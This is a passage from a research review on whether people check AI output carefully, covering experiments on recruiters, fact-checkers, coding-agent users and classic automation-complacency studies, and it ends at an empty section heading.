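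The model therefore shows that a better tool can lower joint accuracy, but not that it usually will. Dell'Acqua went on to compare tools that are right 75% and 85% of the time. In the model, if checking is infallible and has a cost of 0.2, joint accuracy is about 96% with either tool. At a cost of 0.1, the better tool lowers joint accuracy by about half a percentage point, and at 0.3 it raises accuracy by about two points.

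### When an employer might prefer a weaker tool

An earlier paper, *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020), uses the phrase "fall asleep at the wheel" and models the problem from the employer's side. In the model, a firm chooses among projects whose value nobody knows at first. The AI finds the firm's best project with probability *E*. The worker finds a good project with probability *e*, which is also her level of effort, and each extra bit of effort is harder for her than the last. If the AI makes the decision whenever it can, the worker's effort matters only in the remaining cases, so she puts in less as *E* rises.

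In the simplest case, the worker and the firm want the same project and effort costs her *e*²/2. Her best choice is then *e* = 1 − *E*, and the chance that the firm ends up with a good project is

*E* + (1 − *E*)².

This is 1 with no AI, 0.75 when *E* is one half, and 0.81 when *E* is three quarters. The firm would do best with a perfect AI or none. As in Dell'Acqua's model, though, the unaided worker in this example never fails, which makes any imperfect AI look bad.

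Athey and colleagues show that a firm always gains from a better AI if the worker's interests differ enough from the firm's, or if her effort doesn't respond much to the AI's quality. If her effort does respond strongly, the firm could deliberately use a less reliable AI, or even an "antagonistic" one, whose recommendations the worker dislikes so much that she works harder to make her own first. A gentler option is to leave the final decision to the worker. In Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI*, Athey explains that this may be worthwhile even where the AI would decide better, because authority motivates people to pay attention.

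The firm could also pay people to stay alert, but this gets more expensive as the tool improves. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on this problem. Suppose a reviewer earns a bonus for every item that ends up correct, and reviewing an item takes effort she values at $1. If one item in ten is wrong, the bonus has to be at least $10 for reviewing to be worth the effort. If one in a hundred is wrong, the bonus has to be at least $100, and the firm pays it on nearly every item because most were already correct.

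*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion from different assumptions. In its model, a worker divides limited effort among projects, and output is the total number that succeed. If she knows how good the AI is, a better AI always raises output, because she uses the effort she saves to take on more projects. Output can fall as the AI improves only if she overestimates it and withdraws too much effort from each project. If she underestimates it, output still rises, but more slowly. Two firms could therefore disagree about whether the tool helped an employee who tries less hard on each case, if one counts errors per case and the other counts finished work.

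### The recruiter experiment

Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters, each with at least a year of recruitment experience, through an online freelancing platform. They were paid market wages, about $40 an hour on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 that depended on their accuracy. They reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering position and decided whom to interview, judging only by mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills that had tested people's mathematics, so there was a correct answer for every candidate. Recruiters saw a name and a set of buttons, each of which opened another part of the CV, so Dell'Acqua could record clicks as well as time.

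He randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with one of three tools. One tool was nearly perfect because it reported the true result. The other two, prediction programs that software engineers had built for an earlier study, were right about 85% and 75% of the time. All three gave a recommendation on a narrow question and none was a chatbot, so the experiment is evidence about the effort people put into accepting or rejecting advice, not about how they work with a long AI-written answer.

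Each recruiter judged four applications alone and then eight more under the assigned condition, learning after each whether the decision was right. They received no feedback on the remaining 32, which counted toward the results. Recruiters with a tool also read a description of it, including its accuracy. Dell'Acqua excluded 19 people who failed an attention check. Excluding inattentive people could bias a study of attention, but they were spread evenly across the groups, and he reports consistent results with them included.

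| | No AI | 75% tool | 85% tool | Near-perfect tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Score weighted by confidence (1–10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |

The figure for each of the three tools is the unaided group's average plus the tool's estimated effect, adjusted for differences between recruiters. The 75% tool raised accuracy by about three points. The 85% tool raised it by about two, a gain small enough that it could be due to chance. The difference between these two tools is even smaller, and one at least that large would appear about half the time if the tools had the same effect (*p* ≈ 0.5).

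The main finding, that the weaker tool produced better decisions, is based on the second row. Recruiters rated their confidence in each decision from 1 to 5. Decisions were then scored from 1 (wrong, with extreme confidence) to 10 (correct, with extreme confidence), with less confident decisions in between. The group with the weaker tool scored about 0.2 points higher (*p* between 0.05 and 0.06, depending on which characteristics the analysis adjusts for).

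Most of that gap must come from how confident people felt. Turning a wrong decision into a right one can raise its score by nine points at most, so a one-point difference in the percentage of correct decisions can account for only about 0.09 of the 0.2. Since about three quarters of all decisions were right, a group would have scored higher just by being more confident in every decision. The recruiters with the weaker tool had spent longer on each candidate, which may have made them more confident.

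### Did the better tool put anyone to sleep?

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes a much bleaker popular account of the experiment from Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*. Mollick writes that recruiters with high-quality AI "became lazy, careless, and less skilled in their own judgment", made worse decisions than recruiters with low-quality AI or none, and failed to improve over time.

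The comparison with unaided recruiters is wrong, because the group with the 85% tool made slightly more correct decisions than the group without AI. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* also says the group with the weaker tool learned that tool's weaknesses and improved to compensate. But between the first and second halves of the 32 scored applications, accuracy rose by roughly three points with both tools, and slightly more with the better one. Dell'Acqua makes a similar claim in his abstract, but his own comparison shows the group with the weaker tool three points ahead of the unaided recruiters in each half. Any special learning by this group must have happened during the practice rounds.

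Recruiters with the 85% tool spent about a second and a half less on each application than those without AI, a difference that could easily be chance. Recruiters with the 75% tool spent nine or ten seconds more, which is a large and statistically strong effect. Later papers have cited the finding that the better tool cut time by almost 40%, but that figure compares it with the weaker tool. The claim that a good tool makes people lazy is more naturally tested against how hard they work with no tool, and that comparison shows no clear drop. The effect that needs explaining is the extra time recruiters spent with the weaker tool.

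The recruiters may have been checking more carefully, as Dell'Acqua thinks. However, they didn't click significantly more often, so they weren't uncovering much more of each CV. They may have spent the extra time thinking harder about the same information. It is also possible that a less accurate tool's advice conflicts more often with what recruiters can see in the CV, and that these conflicts take time to resolve. In that case, people would slow down even if they had no opinion of the tool's overall quality.

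The recruiters with the 85% tool don't seem to have followed it blindly either. If they had, they would have been right 85% of the time. They were right 74% of the time, so for every 100 applications they must have rejected at least ten more right recommendations than wrong ones. A rough estimate, based on the share of recommendations they followed, is that of about 26 errors per 100 applications, about 18 came from rejecting good advice and 7 from accepting bad advice. By this estimate, underreliance caused more of their errors than overreliance did.

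By the same arithmetic, recruiters using the 75% tool would have had to catch about 24 of its 25 errors per 100 applications, because they followed only 53% of its recommendations and were still right 75% of the time. This is hard to believe of people who were right 72% of the time on their own. The rate of following may mean something slightly different in that group, so these estimates shouldn't carry much weight.

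Dell'Acqua also used the random assignment to estimate how following the tool more often affects performance. Among recruiters with the 75% or 85% tool, he found that following it more often lowered the confidence-weighted score, although the effect on correct decisions was indistinguishable from zero. The method assumes that being given the better tool affected results only by making people follow it more. This is doubtful, because the tools also differed in accuracy and the recruiters differed in how long they looked.

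### Experienced recruiters

About 72% of the recruiters agreed that they had considerable experience in recruitment. Compared with unaided recruiters of similar experience, they gained about three points of accuracy from the 75% tool and one point from the 85% tool. The less experienced recruiters gained almost nothing from the weaker tool and 2.5 points from the better one. The roughly 30% who had used AI advice in recruiting before also gained more from the weaker tool, 4.6 points compared with less than one from the better tool.

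Dell'Acqua concludes that experienced people account for the benefit of the weaker tool, because they think independently and can contribute something of their own. This is reasonable, but only 47 recruiters with experience of AI advice remained after exclusions, about a dozen per condition, and the margins of error are as large as many of the differences.

The clearest difference appears with the near-perfect tool, where recruiters' independent thinking could only lower their accuracy. Recruiters who had never used AI advice reached about 86% accuracy with this tool, and those who had used AI advice before reached 81%, although the instructions told both groups that the tool was right more than 99% of the time. Recruiters with experience of fallible tools may have applied the same habits to one that was almost always right.

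### Collins's objections

Collins questions the usual lesson from the experiment. Always following the 85% tool would have given better results than any group achieved, except the group with the near-perfect tool, which did equally well. Recruiters with the 75% tool did about as well as the tool alone would have, while those with the 85% tool were more than ten points less accurate than their tool. Collins therefore argues that the recruiters intervened too much, and that the firm should remove them from simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to keep them attentive.

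That seems right for this task, but it is less clear that it applies to hiring in general. Dell'Acqua asked recruiters to judge one ability for which he had test results, and to ignore everything else about the candidate. Firms rarely have scores for the other qualities they care about, and applicants can tailor a CV to score well with a program. A person may add more in those cases, though the experiment doesn't measure how much.

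Collins also objects that the accuracy figure may not have caused the difference, because the two descriptions varied in other ways. The better tool had performed "very well" rather than "well", the company was "very pleased" with it rather than "pleased", and it had made "a few" mistakes on close calls rather than "some". Any of these words could have changed how people behaved. Collins suspects that the percentages had no effect, and suggests giving the better tool the more modest description to see whether the problem goes away.

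Eight practice rounds were too few for recruiters to learn much about the tools directly. An 85% tool makes 1.2 errors in eight tries on average, and a 75% tool makes two, so many recruiters will have seen the same number of errors from either. Their main source of information was probably the description. If so, the experiment tested a tool's reputation at least as much as its quality. That is still relevant to how hard people work when a tool *seems* good, but a firm could change a tool's reputation without making the tool worse. Collins doesn't expect the difference in accuracy to replicate, but is more optimistic about the difference in time.

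### Later tests of AI quality and effort

Nobody seems to have repeated the recruiter experiment, but *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested the same trade-off on a much larger scale. In the first experiment, 1,501 Americans each judged whether 30 statements were true, with a bonus for every correct answer. Each statement came with a link to a Google search and GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true. GPT-4o had no web access, and the researchers had adjusted its estimates to make them well calibrated.

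People put in less effort when the AI was confident, spending around 40% less time on a statement it rated certainly true than on one it rated 50% likely to be true. This drop in effort could have been large enough for more informative estimates to reduce accuracy, in which case a designer would do better to blur them. Agarwal and colleagues tested for this by plotting people's accuracy against the AI's estimate, and found no sign of it. On average, people were more accurate when the AI's estimate was more informative.

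A second experiment compared people who saw the AI's estimates with people who knew only the overall share of true statements.

| | Without the AI's estimates | With the AI's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 68.9% | 72.3% |
| Seconds per statement | 48.3 | 44.6 |
| Used outside sources | 69% | 63% |

The people who saw the estimates put in a little less effort and got more answers right. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much the reduced effort had worsened the information people found for themselves. The loss was close to zero overall, but where the AI was confident that a statement was false, people's own information became about three percentage points less likely to point to the right answer.

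People lost more accuracy through the opposite mistake, relying too little on the AI. When the AI was fairly confident in either direction, they would have done better to follow it than to combine its estimate with their own view. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mainly to people's overconfidence in what they had found out themselves. Removing that overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting people's opinion of the AI would have added only 0.1. The participants were amateurs, whereas an earlier study found that radiologists judged their own information well but gave the AI's too little weight.

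These findings make the strong version of Dell'Acqua's claim less likely, but the two experiments varied different things. Participants in the fact-checking study saw one AI's confidence change from statement to statement, so they knew which statements they could check less carefully. A recruiter who knows only that her tool is right 85% of the time can't tell which recommendations are doubtful, so if she relaxes, she does so on all of them.

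Agarwal and colleagues also projected the effect of a much stronger AI, assuming that people respond to a stated probability the same way whichever model produced it. GPT-5.6 Sol with web access classified 86.4% of statements correctly on its own, compared with 73.3% for GPT-4o in the experiment. People who saw its estimates would be right 83.0% of the time, compared with 74.1% for people who saw GPT-4o's. The stronger AI would make people considerably more accurate, but they would now do slightly worse than the AI alone.

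Experiments on professional work haven't found that better models make people's work worse, but their findings differ on whether it improves. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers one of 13 language models or none. Having a model raised the average grade from 3.3 to 3.9 out of 7. Each year of progress in the models cut the time people took by about 8%, but the quality of their finished work stayed flat across model generations, even though the models' own work got better.

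Merali suggests that people aim for a fixed standard and stop when they reach it. This would be a mild form of effort substitution, in which a better tool saves time instead of improving the work. The pay scheme may have encouraged this, since participants earned $15 for anything that scored at least 2 and another $15 for a score of 5 or more. They also had to use the models through a plain chat window with few tools, so they may have been unable to use some of the newer models' abilities however hard they tried.

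Quality did rise in an earlier experiment with 300 professional translators. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) found that a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model made translators 12.3% faster and raised their grades by 0.18 standard deviations. Less skilled translators gained four times as much as the others. Together, the two experiments suggest that the job affects whether people use a better tool to improve their work or to finish sooner.

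*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis of experiments on people working with AI, found that the best predictor of whether AI helped was whether the AI or the person was better at the task alone. People with AI did much better than people without it when the AI was better, but there was no such gain when the person was better. The studies compared differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't rule out that people tried less hard in some of them, but if they did, it usually wasn't enough to cancel the benefit.

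### Other reasons for doing less

People may also put in less effort with AI for reasons that have little to do with how good it is. Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* describes an experiment in the Netherlands and the United States in which some participants saw output labelled as AI work and others saw it labelled as human work. Those shown the AI label found the task less meaningful and were less likely to contribute a slogan of their own. If work feels less meaningful once a machine has done part of it, people might try less hard even with a mediocre tool. Dell'Acqua's recruiters behaved differently, since those with the weakest AI spent the most time, but they may not have felt that the AI had taken over the interesting part of judging candidates.

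The amount of effort required also matters. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people review suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to correct the ones they rejected, as Dell'Acqua's model predicts when *C* goes up. The model also predicts that people will check more when a correct answer is worth more to them, but bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. The bonuses may have been too small to matter, or people may not weigh effort against reward as neatly as the model assumes.

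Beck and colleagues also found that people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who favoured automation. They had measured these attitudes a week before the task, in a survey that seemed unrelated, so the task can't have shaped the answers. The result fits the idea that people look less closely at a tool they believe in. But the attitudes weren't randomly assigned, and sceptics may simply be people who read everything more carefully.

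## What decides whether people check an AI answer?

Sceptics may catch more errors because they expect more of them, which gives them a better reason to look. Checking takes time, so it pays only when an error is likely enough and serious enough. Let *q* be the chance that an answer is wrong, *L* the loss if nobody notices the error, and *C* the cost of checking, all in the same units. If a check always finds the error, it is worth making when

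*q* × *L* > *C*.

Real checks miss things. If *d* is the chance that a check would catch an error, the condition becomes

*q* × *d* × *L* > *C*.

### A worked case

Suppose an analyst asks an AI tool for a figure to put in a client's report. One in ten of these answers is wrong, and a wrong figure that reaches the client creates four hours of extra work for her. Checking the source takes ten minutes and catches 80% of errors. A check therefore saves her an average of 0.1 × 0.8 × 240 minutes, or 19.2 minutes, so she should check. If the other numbers stay the same, she should keep checking as long as the tool is wrong more than about 5% of the time.

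She has to decide using her own estimates, however, and any of them could be off.

| What she believes | Minutes a check seems to save | Minutes it seems to cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true values | 19.2 | 10 | Check |
| The tool is wrong 3% of the time | 5.8 | 10 | Skip |
| An error costs one hour | 4.8 | 10 | Skip |
| Checking takes 25 minutes | 19.2 | 25 | Skip |

Each time she wrongly skips a check, she loses about nine minutes on average. She may be slow to notice, because the unchecked figure is right nine times in ten. She can also check too often. If the tool is wrong only 2% of the time but she thinks it is wrong 10% of the time, she spends ten minutes on a check that saves her less than four on average.

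People can also overestimate how many errors a check catches. Suppose the analyst first glances at the figure to see whether it looks plausible, and thinks this catches 80% of errors when it catches only 10%. If 10 of every 100 answers are wrong, she believes two errors remain among the 92 answers that pass. At that error rate of about 2%, checking the source no longer seems worthwhile. But nine errors actually remain among 99 answers, about 9%, so she should still check the source.

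A wrong figure looks the same whatever her reason for not checking it. If the figure was for a rough internal note, where an error would waste five minutes, skipping the check was a sound decision. If she mistakenly believed the tool was wrong only 3% of the time, her reasoning was sound, and better information would help. But she may have known that the figure needed checking and sent it anyway because the phone rang. Telling her the tool's error rate wouldn't prevent that lapse. Research on complacency is largely about such lapses of attention.

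Whether people check an AI answer also depends on who bears the loss if it is wrong. Skipping the check can be right for the person doing the work even when it is wrong for her employer, as with the recruiter in Dell'Acqua's model.

### Explanations that expose errors

Earlier experiments had repeatedly found that people accepted as many wrong AI answers with an explanation as without one. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suspected that checking those explanations had taken about as much effort as doing the task alone. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI named the right exit 80% of the time, roughly as often as people did alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's proposed path drawn on the maze. Whenever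 the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so people could spot the error without solving the maze.

When people saw only the AI's answer, they accepted more wrong answers in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. The drawn path made no clear difference at either size, although the researchers had expected it to help in the medium mazes. It did reduce overreliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares by 50. A path written out as a list of directions ("left, up, right") was no better than no explanation. In one version, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer, but only 15 people saw this version.

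These changes made checking easier and more likely to succeed. Someone who tries to trace a route through 2,500 squares may work hard and still pick the wrong exit. The main measure was which exit people chose, so it can't distinguish people who didn't check the AI's answer from people who checked it and still chose wrong.

The bonus study is better evidence about motive. It used only the largest mazes, and 114 people earned one cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong answers at 50 cents. The mazes were no easier, so some of the overreliance at one cent must have come from people who could have done better but didn't think it worth the effort. In another of the studies, people gave up about two cents more, out of a possible ten, for a drawn path, which was easier to check, than for a written one.

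The drawn path was an unusually good explanation because it made the flaw in every wrong answer visible. A language model's explanation of a wrong answer may contain no visible flaw. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, long explanations raised people's confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. A link to the exact sentence that supports a claim probably makes errors easier to see, as the drawn path did, than three paragraphs of reasoning would.

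### When rejecting an answer means more work

Beck and colleagues also varied effort in their emissions experiment, but at a different point in the task. Each participant checked ten suggested figures against tables from company reports. The researchers wrote the suggestions, modelling the errors on those of real language models. Half the participants also had to enter the correct figure whenever they called a suggestion wrong. This requirement made rejecting a suggestion more work but didn't change the work of judging it.

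The people who had to supply corrections missed more errors, but they also rejected fewer correct suggestions. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, though the difference disappeared after adjusting for age, attitudes to AI and other factors. The requirement therefore made people more reluctant to reject any suggestion, but they didn't necessarily check less carefully. Having to find the right figure may also have shown some of them that the suggestion was correct.

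Many of the missed errors had little to do with willingness to check, because people who don't know the reporting rules can study a table carefully and still accept a wrong figure. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they could recognise only by understanding those rules.

Some of the results fit the cost-benefit account badly. The first three suggestions were all wrong for some participants and all right for others, yet both groups treated the remaining seven in much the same way. If people set their effort by the error rate they have seen, three errors in a row should have made them more careful, although anyone who missed those errors could not have learned from them. The accuracy bonus had no consistent effect. It paid 75 pence to the top 10% of participants, so it was worth about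 7.5 pence to someone with an average chance of winning. Vasconcelos and colleagues paid 50 cents for each maze, so the difference in payment alone may explain why the two findings differ.

People may also care about more than accuracy. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) examines whether people reject AI advice because of how they will look to others, even when no money depends on that impression. Participants in the treatment group followed the AI 4.5 percentage points less often, although they knew it was 85% accurate and their own replacement answers were right only about 25% of the time. Each replacement therefore meant 0.6 fewer correct answers on average, which accounts for the whole drop in performance, from about 81% to 78%. Since these participants already knew how accurate the AI was, telling them would not have corrected their underreliance.

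### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, describe people as less calculating than this. They distinguish "cognitive surrender", which is adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny, from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of the work but stays in charge of the reasoning.

Their experiments used seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose puzzles have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult a GPT-4o chatbot as they worked. For each question, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short rationale. The first experiment had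 359 participants.

| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Consulted the chatbot | – | 54% | 53% |
| Followed it after consulting it | – | 93% | 80% |

People followed 80% of the wrong answers, but the claim that they did so with minimal scrutiny is an inference. Without the chatbot, people got more than half of the questions wrong, and the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones that already tempt people. Someone who thought about the bat-and-ball problem, arrived at ten cents and then saw the chatbot agree would be counted as having surrendered.

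When the chatbot was wrong, accuracy fell by 14 points across all participants with access to it. If it affected only the 53% of cases in which they consulted it, roughly 27 of every 100 consultations led someone to miss a question they would otherwise have answered correctly. That is a lot of harm, but only about a third of the 80 in 100 consultations that count as surrender.

Following the chatbot was defensible here too. It was right about half the time. Unaided people were right 46% of the time, and people with access to it averaged 51% across its right and wrong answers. Until the third experiment, people also earned nothing extra for a correct answer. When *L* is close to zero, checking isn't worth any effort, and Shaw and Nave agree that surrender can be rational. People's confidence is harder to defend. It rose from 65 to 77 on a 100-point scale while their accuracy rose by only about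 five points, although a general feeling of confidence needn't match a percentage exactly.

In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every question whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% among people who got neither money nor feedback, and they followed its right answers slightly more often. Many people could therefore judge the answers better when they had a reason to. But the experiment can't separate the effect of the payment, which gave people more reason to be right, from the effect of the feedback, which showed them how unreliable the chatbot was. It also can't show whether the people who still followed wrong answers had stopped thinking or had tried to solve the puzzle and failed.

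In the second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per question didn't increase reliance on the chatbot. People with the limit followed 72% of its wrong answers, and people with unlimited time followed 75%. A time limit should make checking harder, but asking the chatbot also used up some of the 30 seconds, which may be why reliance didn't increase.

People who save effort when nothing is at stake, and who often fall for trick questions anyway, would produce much the same results as this work found. The results therefore don't require a third mode of human thought alongside intuition and deliberation, although Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents them as evidence that AI has created one. Still, paying people to be accurate doesn't remove the influence of bad advice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that even wrong advice made people less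 willing to admit ignorance, although they had an incentive to be accurate.

Other researchers have applied the idea of cognitive surrender outside the laboratory. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) finds that students with generative AI spent less time on mathematics problems and retained less, and that the pattern varied with age and supervision. The paper interprets this as a sign of cognitive surrender in a large population. But if students behave differently under supervision, many of them probably know what they are doing, so their behavior looks more like a choice than a lapse. They may care more about finishing than about learning. Study times and test results can't show which explanation is right.

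An alternative is to ask people, as researchers from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University did in a 2025 survey of knowledge workers, *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*. The reductions in cognitive effort it describes are self-reported. A respondent can explain that she was short of time or thought an error wouldn't matter, which a record of her clicks wouldn't show. But she can't report a check that she never noticed skipping. Her work may also have felt easier because the AI wrote the first draft, even if she checked it as carefully as ever, so less reported effort doesn't necessarily mean more accepted errors.

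### Watching people work with a chatbot

Records of people's behaviour can show what they did before accepting an error. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) logged the clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting of 77 people who used a chatbot to rank survival equipment, summarise an article and plan a trip. They had planted plausible errors in the chatbot's replies and measured how much these affected the finished work.

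Participants who let fewer errors through tended to read the task carefully at the start and to edit text after pasting it. Those who let more through often skipped the initial reading, pasted whole sections and kept going back to the chatbot's replies. Some of them hesitated over a false statement and checked it by asking the chatbot a follow-up question, then accepted the statement anyway.

These are correlations, and the conditions encouraged haste. The researchers set time limits that would make people need the chatbot, and told them they might earn less unless they used it and took the work seriously. A participant may have pasted a whole section because she trusted it, because she was running out of time or because she thought the researchers wanted her to. Liu and colleagues compared their interpretations with what participants said about their strategies, which helps, but people don't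 always know why they accepted something.

### Checking the work of agents

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, can produce far more than anyone wants to read. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its work without much checking. People using coding agents mostly described looking at the visible result. One tested a few functions and moved on without reading the code, and another seldom looked at what the agent was doing unless something didn't work.

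Some of the 12 people skipped checks on purpose, because the stakes were low or a deadline was close. One called this "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Another said that when very busy, they might not even notice they were skipping checks. A third didn't realise they had stopped checking until the AI cited an article that didn't exist. People therefore seem to skip checks both deliberately and without noticing, but 12 people's recollections can't show how common each is.

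The same researchers then watched 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had an error that made an automatic test fail, and in two it had a "silent" defect that the test missed. The instructions had warned that the test covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results.

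They had rarely just skipped checking. The table shows how far they got.

| | Silent-defect tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the automatic test | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more defects in other ways. Most losses occurred because people ran checks that could not have found the problem. In one task, the program should have subtracted refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Running the supplied example again wouldn't necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, since the balance should be zero. Some participants asked the agent to check its own work without saying what to look for.

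In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. Like the analyst who overrates a quick glance, they seem to have mainly misjudged *d* in the inequality, the chance that their check would find an error. More experienced programmers did better. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, although these groups had only seven and six people. Frequent use of AI agents made no difference.

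Time spent on a task is a less reliable sign of careful checking than it seems. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but some of the extra time presumably went into repairing the code. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they caught the defect, perhaps because they were reading. Someone who judged diligence by keystrokes could therefore rate the less careful work as more careful.

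Low stakes may also have played a part, as one participant said afterwards that the tasks hadn't seemed important enough for more effort. Each task involved a single function, so length can't have been the main obstacle. Reading all of a real agent's output could take longer than doing the work by hand, and Dissanayake and colleagues cite Fan and others (2026), who found that repeatedly checking AI-written code can cause fatigue. Because these tasks were short, the evidence on what people inspect when the output is too long to read comes mainly from the interviews.

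Participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and their success with silent defects then rose from 28% to 51%. They checked about as often as before but recognised more of the defects, and their confidence hardly changed. Seeing an error also seemed to make people more careful for a short while. When a silent defect came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, participants fixed 12 of 24. When the agent completed one task correctly in between, they fixed 1 of 11. People may raise their estimate of the error rate after a failure and lower it again after a single success. However, the 1 of 11 figure comes from only six people, and some tasks were much harder than others.

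## Do the older findings on automation complacency hold for language models?

The programmers in the last experiment caught more hidden defects just after the coding agent visibly failed, and fewer once it succeeded again. Long before language models existed, aviation psychologists described something similar in pilots, who seemed to stop watching instruments that nearly always worked. Checking a page of medical reasoning is very different from checking a warning light, though people who warn about chatbots often cite the aviation research.

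### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency means monitoring a system too little, while automation bias means letting the system's output replace one's own weighing of the evidence in a decision. A pharmacist whose software flags dangerous drug combinations is complacent if she stops checking prescriptions for such combinations herself, even though the software misses quite a few of them. She shows automation bias if the software recommends a dose and she dispenses it without considering the patient's weight, which is on the same screen.

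Researchers sort the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. In a commission error, a person acts on the system's wrong advice. Complacency leads mainly to omission errors, while automation bias can lead to either.

Most researchers had studied the two faults separately until Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explained both by attention. Someone with several jobs to do has limited attention. If a machine does one of the jobs well, checking it rarely turns up a problem, so she attends to the others. As long as nothing goes wrong, this seems safe, and she checks the machine even less. If she notices a failure, she watches it more closely for a while. With a decision aid, she looks less at the raw information that could show the advice to be wrong, or looks at it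 without taking it in.

According to Parasuraman and Manzey, complacency occurs when other tasks compete for attention, and both experts and beginners are prone to it. If complacency requires competing tasks, a person whose only task is to watch the machine should monitor it well.

### The founding experiments

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had found this in two experiments with 40 people, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Participants used a flight simulator on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for malfunctions. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either low or high; for others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

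After about 20 minutes, the people with a constant routine had become much worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed. They caught roughly a third of them, while those with the changing routine caught about four fifths. When monitoring was the only task, people caught nearly all the failures, however reliable the routine was. The constant group included people whose routine was consistently poor, so steady performance may be enough to make people stop watching a machine, even when it performs badly.

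The best-known experiment on omission and commission errors, published by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in 1999, used a similar simulator. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes how 80 students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while responding to gauges and to points on a map. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

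| | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid got right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid failed to announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.9 | – |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

People often quote the middle two rows without the other two. With the aid, the students gave about eleven more correct responses on the events it got right, two fewer on the events it missed and four fewer on the events it got wrong, a net gain of about five. If they had kept responding at the same rates, the aid would have stopped helping once it was wrong roughly a fifth of the time.

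The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. They still followed about two thirds of its wrong instructions, so correcting an inflated opinion of the aid can't have been the remedy. Students who felt that the aid relieved them of responsibility followed more wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66). Those who thought it gave wrong instructions more often followed fewer of them (−0.44), though they may have thought so because they had caught more.

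One result fits the attention account badly. Students with the aid looked at the gauges less. If they had moved that attention to the joystick, they should have tracked the target better than students without it, but there was no reliable difference. They also found the work just as hard. In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka found that having another person help with the monitoring made no reliable difference to either kind of error.

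### What the 26% figure measures

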